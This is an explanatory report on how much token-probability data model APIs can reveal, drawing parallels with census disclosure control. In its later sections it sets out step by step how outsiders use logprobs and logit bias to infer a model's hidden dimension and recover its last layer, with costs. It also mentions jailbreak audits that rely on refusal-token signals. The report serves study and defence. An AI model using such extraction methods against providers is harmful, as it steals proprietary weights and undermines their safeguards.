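# How much token probability information model APIs can safely reveal

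## Token probabilities, model APIs and disclosure control

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software around it then picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. Most people see only the words, but developers who use a model through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to send requests to another) can sometimes request the probabilities too.

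It is not obvious how much token probability information a provider can safely reveal. A developer sorting customer complaints can use the probabilities to see whether the model strongly favored one label or rated two about equally, and an auditor can use them to check which model is actually answering. But outsiders can also use them to work out parts of the model's internal structure, train a cheaper imitation, recover text that the provider meant to keep hidden, or search for wordings that get past the model's safety training. Statistical agencies face a similar problem with census tables, where detail makes the tables both more useful and riskier to publish. Some of the methods they use, known as statistical disclosure control, carry over to model APIs much better than others.

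### From a hidden vector to a probability

By the time a model is ready to choose its next token, its layers have condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, which in large models runs to thousands. The last step uses a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary, each row as long as the hidden vector. To score token i, the model multiplies the hidden vector by row wᵢ, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

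zᵢ = wᵢ · h

A token's logit is the dot product of the model's hidden vector and the token's weights. It is a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. In a toy model with a hidden dimension of 3, a hidden vector of (3, −1, 2) and weights of (2, 0, 2) for the token Yes give a logit of 6 + 0 + 4 = 10.

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

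The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary makes the results add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine the logits only up to a shared constant. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is 0.69 higher than another's is about twice as probable. However large the vocabulary, every logit is computed from the same few thousand numbers in h, which matters to anyone trying to infer the model's structure from outside.

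APIs usually report the natural logarithm of a token's probability, called the logprob. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) explains that exponentiating a logprob gives the token's probability, which is conditional on all the preceding tokens. Logarithms are convenient because calculating a sentence's probability means multiplying many small numbers, and logprobs can be added instead.

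Suppose a user puts a yes/no question to a model with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. (Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands.) The model assigns these probabilities to the first token of its answer:

| Token | Probability | Logprob | Under top-3 access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.62 | −0.478 | shown |
| No | 0.31 | −1.171 | shown |
| Maybe | 0.04 | −3.219 | shown |
| Unsure | 0.01 | −4.605 | hidden |
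| 996 others together | 0.02 | – | hidden |

The 0.62 describes how often the model would write Yes if it answered the question afresh many times. It need not match the probability that Yes is correct, or any other real-world probability. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin, ten times each across two wordings, and got heads every time. The models assigned heads average probabilities above 0.99, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. When asked to roll a die, both models always answered 4.

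### What an API lets the user see and change

Almost no provider returns the whole distribution. Providers usually offer top-K access, in which the API reports logprobs for only the K most probable tokens at each position. With K = 3, the user in the example sees −0.478, −1.171 and −3.219 for Yes, No and Maybe, but no logprobs for the other 997 tokens. The three visible probabilities sum to 0.97, so the user knows that the hidden tail mass, the total probability of the other tokens, is 0.03, and that no hidden token has a probability above that.

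Toney-Wails and Wails assigned the missing probability to an artificial "other" token. They warned that this would probably make their entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain the next token is, slightly too low. The same happens in the running example, where the entropy is 1.29 bits with "other" at 0.03. It is 1.52 bits with the full distribution, in which the last 0.02 is spread evenly over 996 tokens.

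That subtraction works only if the reported numbers are the true ones. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about GPT-4o mini, one participant reported that OpenAI omitted special tokens, such as the one that begins a call to an outside function, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to fill the gap. This is a user's account of tests, and OpenAI's reference pages don't mention the practice. Such rescaling would keep the ratio of Yes to No at exactly 2 but hide how much probability the omitted tokens had.

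Temperature changes how often sampling picks unlikely tokens. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. At T = 0.5, the example's Yes rises from 0.62 to about 0.80 and Maybe falls nearly to zero. At T = 2, the highest value that OpenAI's *Create chat completion* permits, Yes falls to about 0.13, and the 996 obscure tokens, if they share their 0.02 evenly, take 73% of the probability. A related setting, top_p, keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a chosen share of the total. With top_p at 0.9, only Yes and No remain, since together they cover 0.93. A provider therefore has to decide whether to report probabilities from before or after these adjustments.

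That choice matters most for logit bias, a setting that lets the user add a number to the logits of chosen tokens. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and notes that the extremes should ban a token or force its selection. If a token has probability p and the user adds b to its logit, its new probability is

p′ = p·exp(b) / (1 − p + p·exp(b))

Adding 5 to the logit for Unsure raises its probability from 0.01 to about 0.60, well into the top three. If the API reports logprobs after applying the bias, the user can reverse the calculation and recover the original probability, which top-3 access was supposed to hide. The odds are now 1.5 to 1, and dividing by exp(5), about 148, gives 0.01. Repeating this for each token would reveal the probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Providers blocked this method in the API changes of 2023 and 2024, and the forum participant found that logit bias no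 longer changed the logprobs OpenAI returned. The participant also found that the bias often failed to change the text unless the request left both temperature and top_p unset.

Some interfaces also return logprobs for prompt tokens, the text the user supplied. Users can then measure the probability a model assigns to an existing document. They can also get around top-K access: a user who appends Unsure to the question and requests the logprob of that last token receives −4.605, no matter how small K is. OpenAI's chat reference lists logprobs for output tokens only. Its older text-completion interface could echo the prompt with logprobs attached, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled the base models davinci-002 and babbage-002, which served that interface, for shutdown on September 28, 2026.

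### What providers offer in December 2026

| Provider | Alternatives per position | Models | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | up to 20 | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off; not GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol | accepted, −100 to 100 |
| OpenAI, Responses | up to 20 | as above | no such setting |
| Google, Vertex AI | 1 to 20 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, by a user's report; no Gemini 3.x model | not confirmed |
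| DeepSeek (as of 2025) | up to 20 | DeepSeek-Chat | not confirmed |
| Anthropic (as of 2025) | none | none | none |
| xAI (as of 2025) | offered, number not confirmed | some Grok models | not confirmed |

DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI may have changed their interfaces since 2025. The DeepSeek figure comes from Toney-Wails and Wails, who used it in their experiments.

OpenAI has raised its limit from 5 alternatives, the maximum given in its tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023), to 20. However, fewer of its top models now offer logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the logprobs, temperature and top_p settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they offer no logprobs. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for Astra in its September 3 entry. Its entry for GPT-6.2, released on November 17,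 does not mention logprobs. The newer Responses interface, described in OpenAI's *Create a model response*, also allows 20 alternatives but omits the logit bias parameter.

OpenAI is also retiring the older models on which many people built logprob-based tools. It will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, as the replacement. Luna still returns logprobs, so OpenAI customers who need probabilities can get them, but from a less capable model.

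Google's July 2025 tutorial, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, showed developers how to request log probabilities (logprobs) for up to 20 alternative tokens per step. Gemini 3.X models no longer return logprobs, according to a reply on Google's developer forum. The reply was to J_Kvt, who had asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the change was a bug or a decision. It called the change "WAI" (working as intended) but gave no reason. J_Kvt still found logprobs working on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though a participant in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported losing them on 2.5 as well. Google's newer Interactions interface has no fields for logprobs, according to the user who started *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

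Documentation is an imperfect guide to which token probabilities an API will return. Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. They could generally get the logprob of the token the model chose, but on several models, requesting two or more alternatives caused a server error. GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives. One developer later got all 20 from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

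Withholding the logprobs of an answer hides less about a model's confidence if the model reasons first than if it answers at once. A reasoning model writes out a chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before it answers, and the logprob of the answer is conditional on that particular chain. Suppose the model in the running example reasons before it replies, and 62 out of 100 of its chains of reasoning conclude Yes. After any one of those 62 chains, the model will put nearly all its probability on Yes, so the API would report a logprob close to 0 and the user would see near-certainty. The user could estimate the 0.62 only by asking many times. Logprobs for the reasoning itself, however, would expose text that the provider may have chosen to hide.

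### How statistical agencies handle a similar choice

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods by which agencies publish useful statistics without exposing confidential facts about the people or firms behind them. Imagine that a census office wants to publish this table for the 60 working adults of a village:

| Occupation | No disability | Disability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 38 | 6 | 44 |
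| Teacher | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 49 | 11 | 60 |

The confidential fact is that the village doctor has a disability. The intruder, the field's term for anyone who tries to extract such a fact, could be a neighbour who knows that the village has only one doctor and reads along the row. In *cellKey*, Meindl (2025) of Austria's national statistical office describes this as the basic weakness of tables of counts, because a category with very few contributors makes individuals easier to identify. Tables of amounts, such as turnover by industry, have a different weakness, because one dominant firm can account for most of a cell's total.

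Suppression leaves the dangerous cell blank. Blanking only that cell fails here because anyone can recover the missing value by subtracting the other cells from the column total (11 − 6 − 4 = 1), so the office has to blank other cells as well. The user with top-3 access found the hidden tail mass of 0.03 in the same way.

Rounding replaces every count with a multiple of a fixed number. If counts are rounded to the nearest 5, the doctor's row reads 0, 0 and 0, and the neighbour cannot tell whether the village has any doctors, let alone any with a disability.

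Noise adds a small random error to each count. In one of Meindl's example schemes, a true count of 1 becomes 0 about 52% of the time, 2 about 45% of the time, and 3 or 4 otherwise, so the errors average zero. A true 0 always stays 0, which agencies often want because some combinations are impossible and a positive count would look absurd. But this means that whenever the doctor's cell shows 2 or more, the neighbour knows the true count was not 0, and since the village has only one doctor, it must have been 1.

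### Where the comparison is loose

A list of token probabilities resembles a statistical agency's table whose cells add up to a known total. Top-K access is a form of suppression, reporting fewer decimal places is rounding, and a provider can add noise to logprobs much as an agency adds it to counts. But agencies and providers protect different things. An agency protects facts about people, and it can often identify the cell that creates the risk. A provider protects the model's weights, the abilities it paid to train, hidden text such as its own instructions to the model, and the safeguards against misuse. Nothing in the running example is secret in the way the doctor's disability is, and revealing that Unsure has probability 0.01 harms nobody. The harm comes mostly from collecting many such numbers and computing something from them, so a rule that looks for sensitive cells does little to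 prevent it.

The other large difference is that users of a model API choose the queries. A traditional census office decides which tables to publish, checks them against one another and then stops. A model API responds to whatever the user types, as often as the user pays for, and the user can choose prompts solely to make the answers revealing. Some agencies have moved closer to this with websites that build tables on request. Meindl points out that suppression becomes difficult on these sites, because choosing which cells to blank requires knowing every possible table in advance. Agencies turned instead to the cell key method, which adds the same noise to a cell whenever it is made up of the same people. But even these sites draw on a fixed set of records, while the possible prompts to a language model are effectively endless.

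Withholding also achieves less for a provider than for a statistical office. When an office blanks a cell, along with enough others to prevent anyone from recovering it by subtraction, it has stopped publishing that count. A provider that switches off logprobs still publishes the model's words, and each word is a random draw from the distribution it withheld. Someone who asks the example question 10,000 times and counts the answers will usually estimate the probability of Yes to within about 0.01. Rare tokens are much better protected, because a token with a probability of 0.00002 appears on average once in 50,000 attempts.

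## What users do with token probabilities and how much detail they need

A user who wants only the model's answer needs no probabilities. A developer sorting complaints needs the probabilities of a handful of labels, while a researcher measuring how well a model predicts a novel needs the probability of every word in it, even those the model gave a tiny probability. Most uses work with far fewer than the 20 alternatives that OpenAI allows, though a few don't work even with all 20.

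### Labels and cutoffs

A developer can turn a model into a classifier by asking it for a one-word label. If the API also returns the label's probability, the developer can choose the cutoff. For example, if missing an urgent complaint is twice as bad as escalating an ordinary one, the best policy is to escalate whenever the probability of "urgent" exceeds 1/3, provided the probabilities are accurate. With only two labels and no probabilities, the developer can't change the cutoff from 1/2.

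Only the probabilities of the competing labels matter here, so the developer in the running example can ignore Maybe and everything below it. Two decimal places are enough, because rounding to the nearest 0.01 moves a probability by at most 0.005, and only cases within 0.005 of the cutoff can land on the wrong side. One decimal place is too coarse, because 0.57 and 0.62 both become 0.6 and a cutoff of 0.6 can't separate them.

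The answer labels a user needs are sometimes missing from the visible list of token probabilities. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini yes/no questions in three phrasings. Both labels were always visible with two of the phrasings, but with the third, "yes" or "no" was missing in five of GPT-4o mini's cases. Rewording the prompt can therefore sometimes make a longer list unnecessary.

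### Spotting wrong answers

Users often treat a token's probability as a sign of whether the answer is right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, each picked a letter and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The study compared these ratings with the letter's token probability using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect). Stated confidence had an AUROC between about 0.5 and 0.7, while token probability did better for every model, at 0.70 to 0.87. The stated ratings were of little use because they hardly varied, with all the models giving ratings above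 80 whether they were right or wrong.

For GPT-4o, the best cutoff on token probability split the answers into a group that was 98% correct and a group that was 66% correct. That cutoff rounds to 100%, as do the best cutoffs for GPT-4 and two of Google's Gemma 2 models, so two digits, which were enough for the complaints, would not separate these two groups. The useful information is how far the probability falls short of 1, and after rounding, the logprob of the second most likely token shows this better than that of the most likely token. If Yes has probability 0.9996 and No has 0.0003, the logprob of Yes is −0.0004, which rounds to zero at two decimal places, while the logprob of No is still −8.11.

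Later work favors token probabilities less consistently. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text that preceded them when measuring their probabilities. Across five open models and four sets of questions, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Stated confidence fell between the two, at 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the context clearly reversed which method did better. An API that returns logprobs for output tokens automatically provides the better kind, because it reports each token's probability in the context in which the model generated it.

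Repeated sampling, the other alternative, needs no logprobs, but 100 samples would still estimate the running example's probability of 0.62 with a standard error of about 0.05. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the methods using GPT-4.1 mini and 50 questions from GPQA, a difficult science test. All three signals it tested were weak on these hard questions. Agreement among samples (how often the model repeated its answer) had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability of "True" when the model assessed its own answer. With 50 questions, each correlation has a standard error of around 0.14, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

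The case for sampling is stronger when answers are long. Probability is split among the many correct ways to word a paragraph, so a low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to say the same thing. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, favors grouping sampled answers by meaning over using token probabilities.

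### Scores from a model acting as judge

Developers often have a model grade another model's work, or its own. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solve math problems and then judge, yes or no, whether each solution was correct. They scored each solution in two ways: by the verdict, and by the probability of yes divided by the combined probability of yes and no. The probability gave a higher AUROC in all six combinations of model and problem set. On grade-school problems, it raised AUROC from 0.703 to 0.848 for Gemma 3 and from 0.582 to 0.873 for Qwen2.5. Using only the top 20 logprobs changed these figures by less than 0.0001, since yes and no were nearly always among them.

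Rounding could do more damage than the cap. Between 68% and 96% of the probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. For Gemma 3 on the grade-school problems, 1,270 out of 1,319 were in that range, and rounding to two decimal places would reduce them to six values (0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00). Someone with time to check only the 66 most suspicious solutions might have to choose among large groups with the same rounded probability.

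Gulati and Wunder also trained a detector on the models' internal activations, which users of a closed model can't see. When a reviewer could check 5% of the solutions, the detector caught between 1 and 23 percentage points more of the errors than the yes probability did. But when they trained it on one problem set and applied it to the other, it ranked solutions worse than the yes probability did in five out of six cases. Logprobs may therefore be the safer choice for outside users who can't retrain a detector for every new task, even if they could see the activations.

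Users who want a weighted average of a model's possible grades need the probability of every grade. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o mini rate 96,800 journal articles on the four-point scale of Britain's national research assessment. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 4, the weighted average is 3.3, which separates the article from the many that get a 3. These averages matched the official ratings of the departments the articles came from slightly better than the plain scores did. The study used departmental ratings because the ratings of individual articles no longer exist. Asking the model to write out a percentage for each grade made the match substantially worse.

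The API returned five alternatives to Thelwall and Yang, enough to cover their four grades. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computed a confidence score from the probabilities of all ten digits that could follow "0.", so a limit of five would have been too low. Probabilities rounded to two decimal places are precise enough for both uses, because the rounding shifts the average by at most 0.05 on the four-point scale and 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1.

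### Multiple-choice tests and perplexity

To measure accuracy on a multiple-choice test, a researcher needs to know only which option letter has the highest probability, and the model's answer at temperature 0 shows that. In some other benchmarks, the model has to choose which of several full sentences best continues a passage. To score these, the researcher has to add up the logprobs of all the tokens in each option, including options the model would almost never write.

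Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts an existing text, has the same requirement. To compute it, a researcher averages the logprobs of the text's tokens, reverses the sign and exponentiates. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

Rare tokens can dominate a perplexity calculation. Take a ten-token text in which nine tokens have probability 0.62, like Yes in the running example, and one has probability 0.00002, like one of the 996 obscure tokens. The logprobs are −0.478 nine times and −10.8 once, which gives a perplexity of about 4.5. The rare token contributes more than 70% of the sum of the logprobs. Rounding to two decimal places turns its probability into 0.00, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the perplexity becomes infinite. If a researcher replaces the zero with 0.005, about the largest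 value that could have rounded to it, the perplexity is 2.6, which makes the model look much better than it is.

Rounding the logprob instead of the probability mostly solves this. Rounding to one decimal place changes each logprob by at most 0.05, so the perplexity changes by at most about 5%.

Users are limited more by which probabilities they can get than by how precise those probabilities are. A token with probability 0.00002 rarely appears in a top-20 list, and OpenAI's chat interface returns no logprobs for text that the user supplies. The main test in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* needed logprobs for supplied text, but closed APIs didn't provide them, so the researchers used yes/no questions as a weaker substitute.

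### Calibration, with and without visible probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. About 70% of the answers to which it gives probability 0.7 should be right. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into bins by probability and find the gap between the average probability and the share of correct answers in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with fuller bins given more weight. Two decimal places are normally enough for this, since rounding to two places changes a probability by at most 0.005, and the errors researchers find are much larger.

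*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, using the probabilities they gave the letters A to D on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 15.8 points on average. For the smaller Gemma 3 model, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Most commercial APIs serve chat models, so their users probably get the less calibrated probabilities. Percentages stated by the chat models were even less reliable. When the models were asked about each option in turn, ECE averaged 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.29 for the probability of "true".

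A user who can see the probabilities can correct some of this miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides every answer's log-odds by one number, chosen to fit a set of questions with known answers. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) showed that the user can make this correction without seeing the probabilities, as long as the API accepts a logit bias.

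Their method uses the bias to test whether a hidden probability exceeds a threshold. In the running example, Yes has two-thirds of the combined probability of Yes and No, so its logit is 0.69 higher than No's. To test whether Yes has a share of at least 60%, the auditor subtracts ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, from its logit. The model still answers Yes, so the share is at least 60%. To test 70%, the auditor subtracts 0.85, and the answer changes to No, so the share is below 70%.

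Repeating this would eventually pin down the probability, but Plaud and colleagues make only one query per question, at a random threshold. They can then estimate, for example, the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Let s be the hidden probability and t a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the statement is true and s is below t, the auditor records a penalty of 2(1 − t). If the statement is false and s is at least t, the penalty is 2t. Otherwise it is zero. For a true statement, the average penalty over all thresholds is

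∫ₛ¹ 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − s)²

This is exactly the Brier score, although the auditor never learns s. Averaging over many questions removes most of the randomness.

The study simulated a restricted API with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its method measured calibration error with one query per question as accurately as reconstructing the probabilities did with four or five. For temperature scaling, one query per question achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with visible probabilities.

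The method uses fewer queries per question but needs more questions. According to the paper's error bounds, cutting the mean squared error of the ECE estimate to a tenth takes about 300 times as many questions, compared with about 30 times if the probabilities are visible. The method also works only for two-way choices and assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. That could be a problem with OpenAI, because users normally get greedy decoding by setting the temperature, and OpenAI's logit bias reportedly often fails when a request does that.

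### Auditing the model behind an API

Some auditors care less about any particular answer than about whether the same model is still producing it. A provider can swap in a compressed version or change the hidden instructions without telling anyone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, detected such changes by sending the single letter "x" and requesting one token of output with its logprobs. Logprobs fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because the provider's hardware processes requests in batches, so a simple check for differences would raise constant false alarms. The test works like this:

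1. Collect a set of responses from before the suspected change and another from after it (ten each in the main experiments).
2. Average each token's logprob within each set. If a token is missing from one response's top-K list, use the lowest logprob in that response.
3. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
4. Shuffle the responses between the two sets many times and recompute S. If few shuffles produce an S as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

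Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, or the removal of about a thousandth of the weights. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes. Its overall AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for tracking accuracy on algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing samples of text. Its uncertainty range overlaps with that of the algebra test, so its clearer advantage is cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with this method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the text samples.

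The team also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The team had no ground truth to check these results against. When it asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details.

The alarm in this field study was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. It required S to exceed 1, meaning that token probabilities had shifted by a typical factor of about 2.7, so logprobs with one decimal place would probably have been enough. Detecting a single step of fine-tuning presumably takes more digits, though the paper doesn't test rounded values. Availability was a greater limitation, since only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs at all. *Token-Efficient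 Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also uses the first output token and assumes a user with no special access. Auditors who want to identify a model, rather than detect a change in it, can sometimes use a fingerprint in the geometry of its outputs.

Some safety audits can't be done with top-K access. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tracked whether a model was leaning toward refusal or compliance at each step of an answer by comparing the logits of about 50 tokens typical of refusals with those of about 50 typical of compliance. With full logits, a rule based on this comparison reduced successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past safety training) from 39.6% of attempts to 13.1%, but it also stopped 46% of the answers to harmless requests written in the style of the attacks.

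The researchers then simulated top-20 access on Llama 3.1 8B. Only 2–3% of the refusal tokens remained visible, and the signal calculated from them had almost no correlation with the signal from full access (−0.12 to −0.01, depending on the attack). Even with the top 200 tokens, the correlation was only 0.04 to 0.47. An audit like this needs logprobs for tokens the auditor chooses, and a provider might offer those only to vetted auditors.

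### The least detail that serves each use

In the running example, rounding to two decimal places keeps Yes at 0.62, above the classifier's cutoff of 0.60. The same rounding turns the probability of each obscure token from 0.00002 into zero. This doesn't affect the classifier, but it makes the perplexity of any text containing one of those tokens infinite.

| Use | Tokens needed | Least precision | Are top-20 output logprobs enough? |
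|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with a cutoff | the competing labels | two digits of probability, more if the cutoff is close to 0 or 1 | yes |
| Spotting wrong answers | the answer, preferably with the runner-up | enough to tell 0.995 from 0.9999 | yes, for short answers |
| Yes/no verdicts from a judge | yes and no | as for wrong answers | yes |
| Graded scores | every grade on the scale | two digits of probability | usually |
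| Multiple-choice accuracy | the option letters | only which is highest | yes, but not if the options are full sentences |
| Calibration | every option | two digits, or one threshold query per question | usually |
| Perplexity | every token of a supplied text | one decimal place of logprob, with small probabilities kept | no |
| Detecting model changes | the top few tokens at one position | one decimal place of logprob for large changes, probably more for small ones | yes |
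| Tracking refusal signals | about 100 chosen tokens at every step | not tested | no |

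## How probabilities reveal a model's internal structure

Someone who collects the probabilities of thousands of tokens over thousands of prompts can work out a model's hidden dimension and recover much of its last layer. This is possible because the model computes every logit from the same short hidden vector, so its outputs vary in far fewer ways than there are tokens in the vocabulary.

### A worked example with five tokens

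The table shows a toy model with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. It lists each token's two weights and its logits for three prompts. Each logit is the dot product of the token's weights and the prompt's hidden vector h. Users can't see the weights or the hidden vectors.

| Token | Weights | Prompt A, h = (3, 4) | Prompt B, h = (4, −3) | Prompt C, h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
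| Yes | (2, 1) | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| No | (1, 0) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Maybe | (0, 1) | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Unsure | (−1, 1) | 1 | −7 | −5 |
| Never | (−2, 1) | −2 | −11 | −10 |

Column C equals 0.6 times column A plus 0.8 times column B. For Yes, that is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. The same multipliers work for all five tokens because C's hidden vector is 0.6 times A's plus 0.8 times B's. Every hidden vector of two numbers is some mix of A's and B's, so any further prompt would also give a column that mixes A and B.

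An outsider can discover this from the logits alone by adding columns until each new one is a mix of the earlier ones. The number of columns needed to build all the others is the table's rank. Here the rank is 2, the same as the hidden dimension, whereas five columns of arbitrary numbers would almost certainly have rank 5. In a model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, after about 4,096 varied prompts, every new list of logits would be a mix of earlier ones.

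In matrix form, let W hold the weights, with one row per token and d columns, and let H hold the hidden vectors of n prompts, one per column. The table of logits is

L = W · H

and the rank of a product can't exceed d, however many tokens or prompts the table covers. It equals d once the prompts are varied enough.

APIs report logprobs, which differ from logits by a constant for each prompt. Subtracting the logprob of Yes from the other logprobs removes that constant, and the differences follow the same multipliers.

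The structure also lets an outsider recover suppressed logits. Suppose the outsider already has columns A and B, and the API shows only the logits of No and Maybe for prompt C, which are 5 and 0. Those two values are enough to find the multipliers 0.6 and 0.8, which give the three hidden logits. The census office had the same problem when it blanked only the doctor's cell.

### Recovering the last layer

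Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to extract precise information about commercial language models in this way. Their method for finding the hidden dimension has three steps:

1. Send more random prompts than the hidden dimension could plausibly be, and collect the logits for each.
2. Compute the singular values of the resulting table. Singular value decomposition splits a table into a sum of simple patterns, each of rank 1, and the singular values measure how large the patterns are.
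3. Sort the singular values and find the largest ratio between neighbors. The number of values before that drop is the estimate.

With exact arithmetic, all the values after the drop would be zero. In practice, rounding errors make them slightly larger than zero. The estimate was within 1 of the true dimension for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method found 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

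The same decomposition gives the last layer, up to a linear transformation. To see what that leaves open, imagine that the toy model's provider doubled every token's first weight and halved the first number in every hidden vector. All the logits would stay the same, so no set of outputs could distinguish the two versions. In general, for any invertible d × d matrix G,

(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · h) = W · h

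An outsider can therefore learn W · G but not G itself. After Carlini and colleagues picked the best-fitting G for each open model, the typical error in the recovered weights was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialized layer.

OpenAI's API returned only the top five logprobs, so the team used logit bias to raise other tokens into the top five, a few at a time. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five models that were available on January 1, 2024.

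| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The team recovered the layers of only ada and babbage, and later deleted the data.

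Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 full distributions from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They still guessed that the dimension was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would make the dimension look larger than it is. They inferred that the model probably had about 7 billion active parameters, the usual size for models of that width.

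The first reason is weak because some models have hidden sizes that are not powers of two, including babbage-002 (1,536) and two of Meta's LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656). It is safer to read the experiment as setting an upper limit of about 4,650 on the hidden size.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

In October 2023, OpenAI stopped providing logprobs for prompt tokens on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and kept them only for base models. These had given outsiders a list of logprobs at every position of a long prompt instead of only at the end. The change can't have been a response to Carlini and colleagues, who notified providers in December. It also took a convenient tool away from users. In the OpenAI forum thread *Yesterday I got this email*, one participant described rewording a prompt about the greatest scientist of the 20th century and watching the probability of "Albert" rise from 26.1% to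 63.2%.

Google and OpenAI responded to the attack in early 2024 by restricting API requests that combined logprobs with logit bias. According to the team's web post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google made its change after a 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI followed on March 3. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

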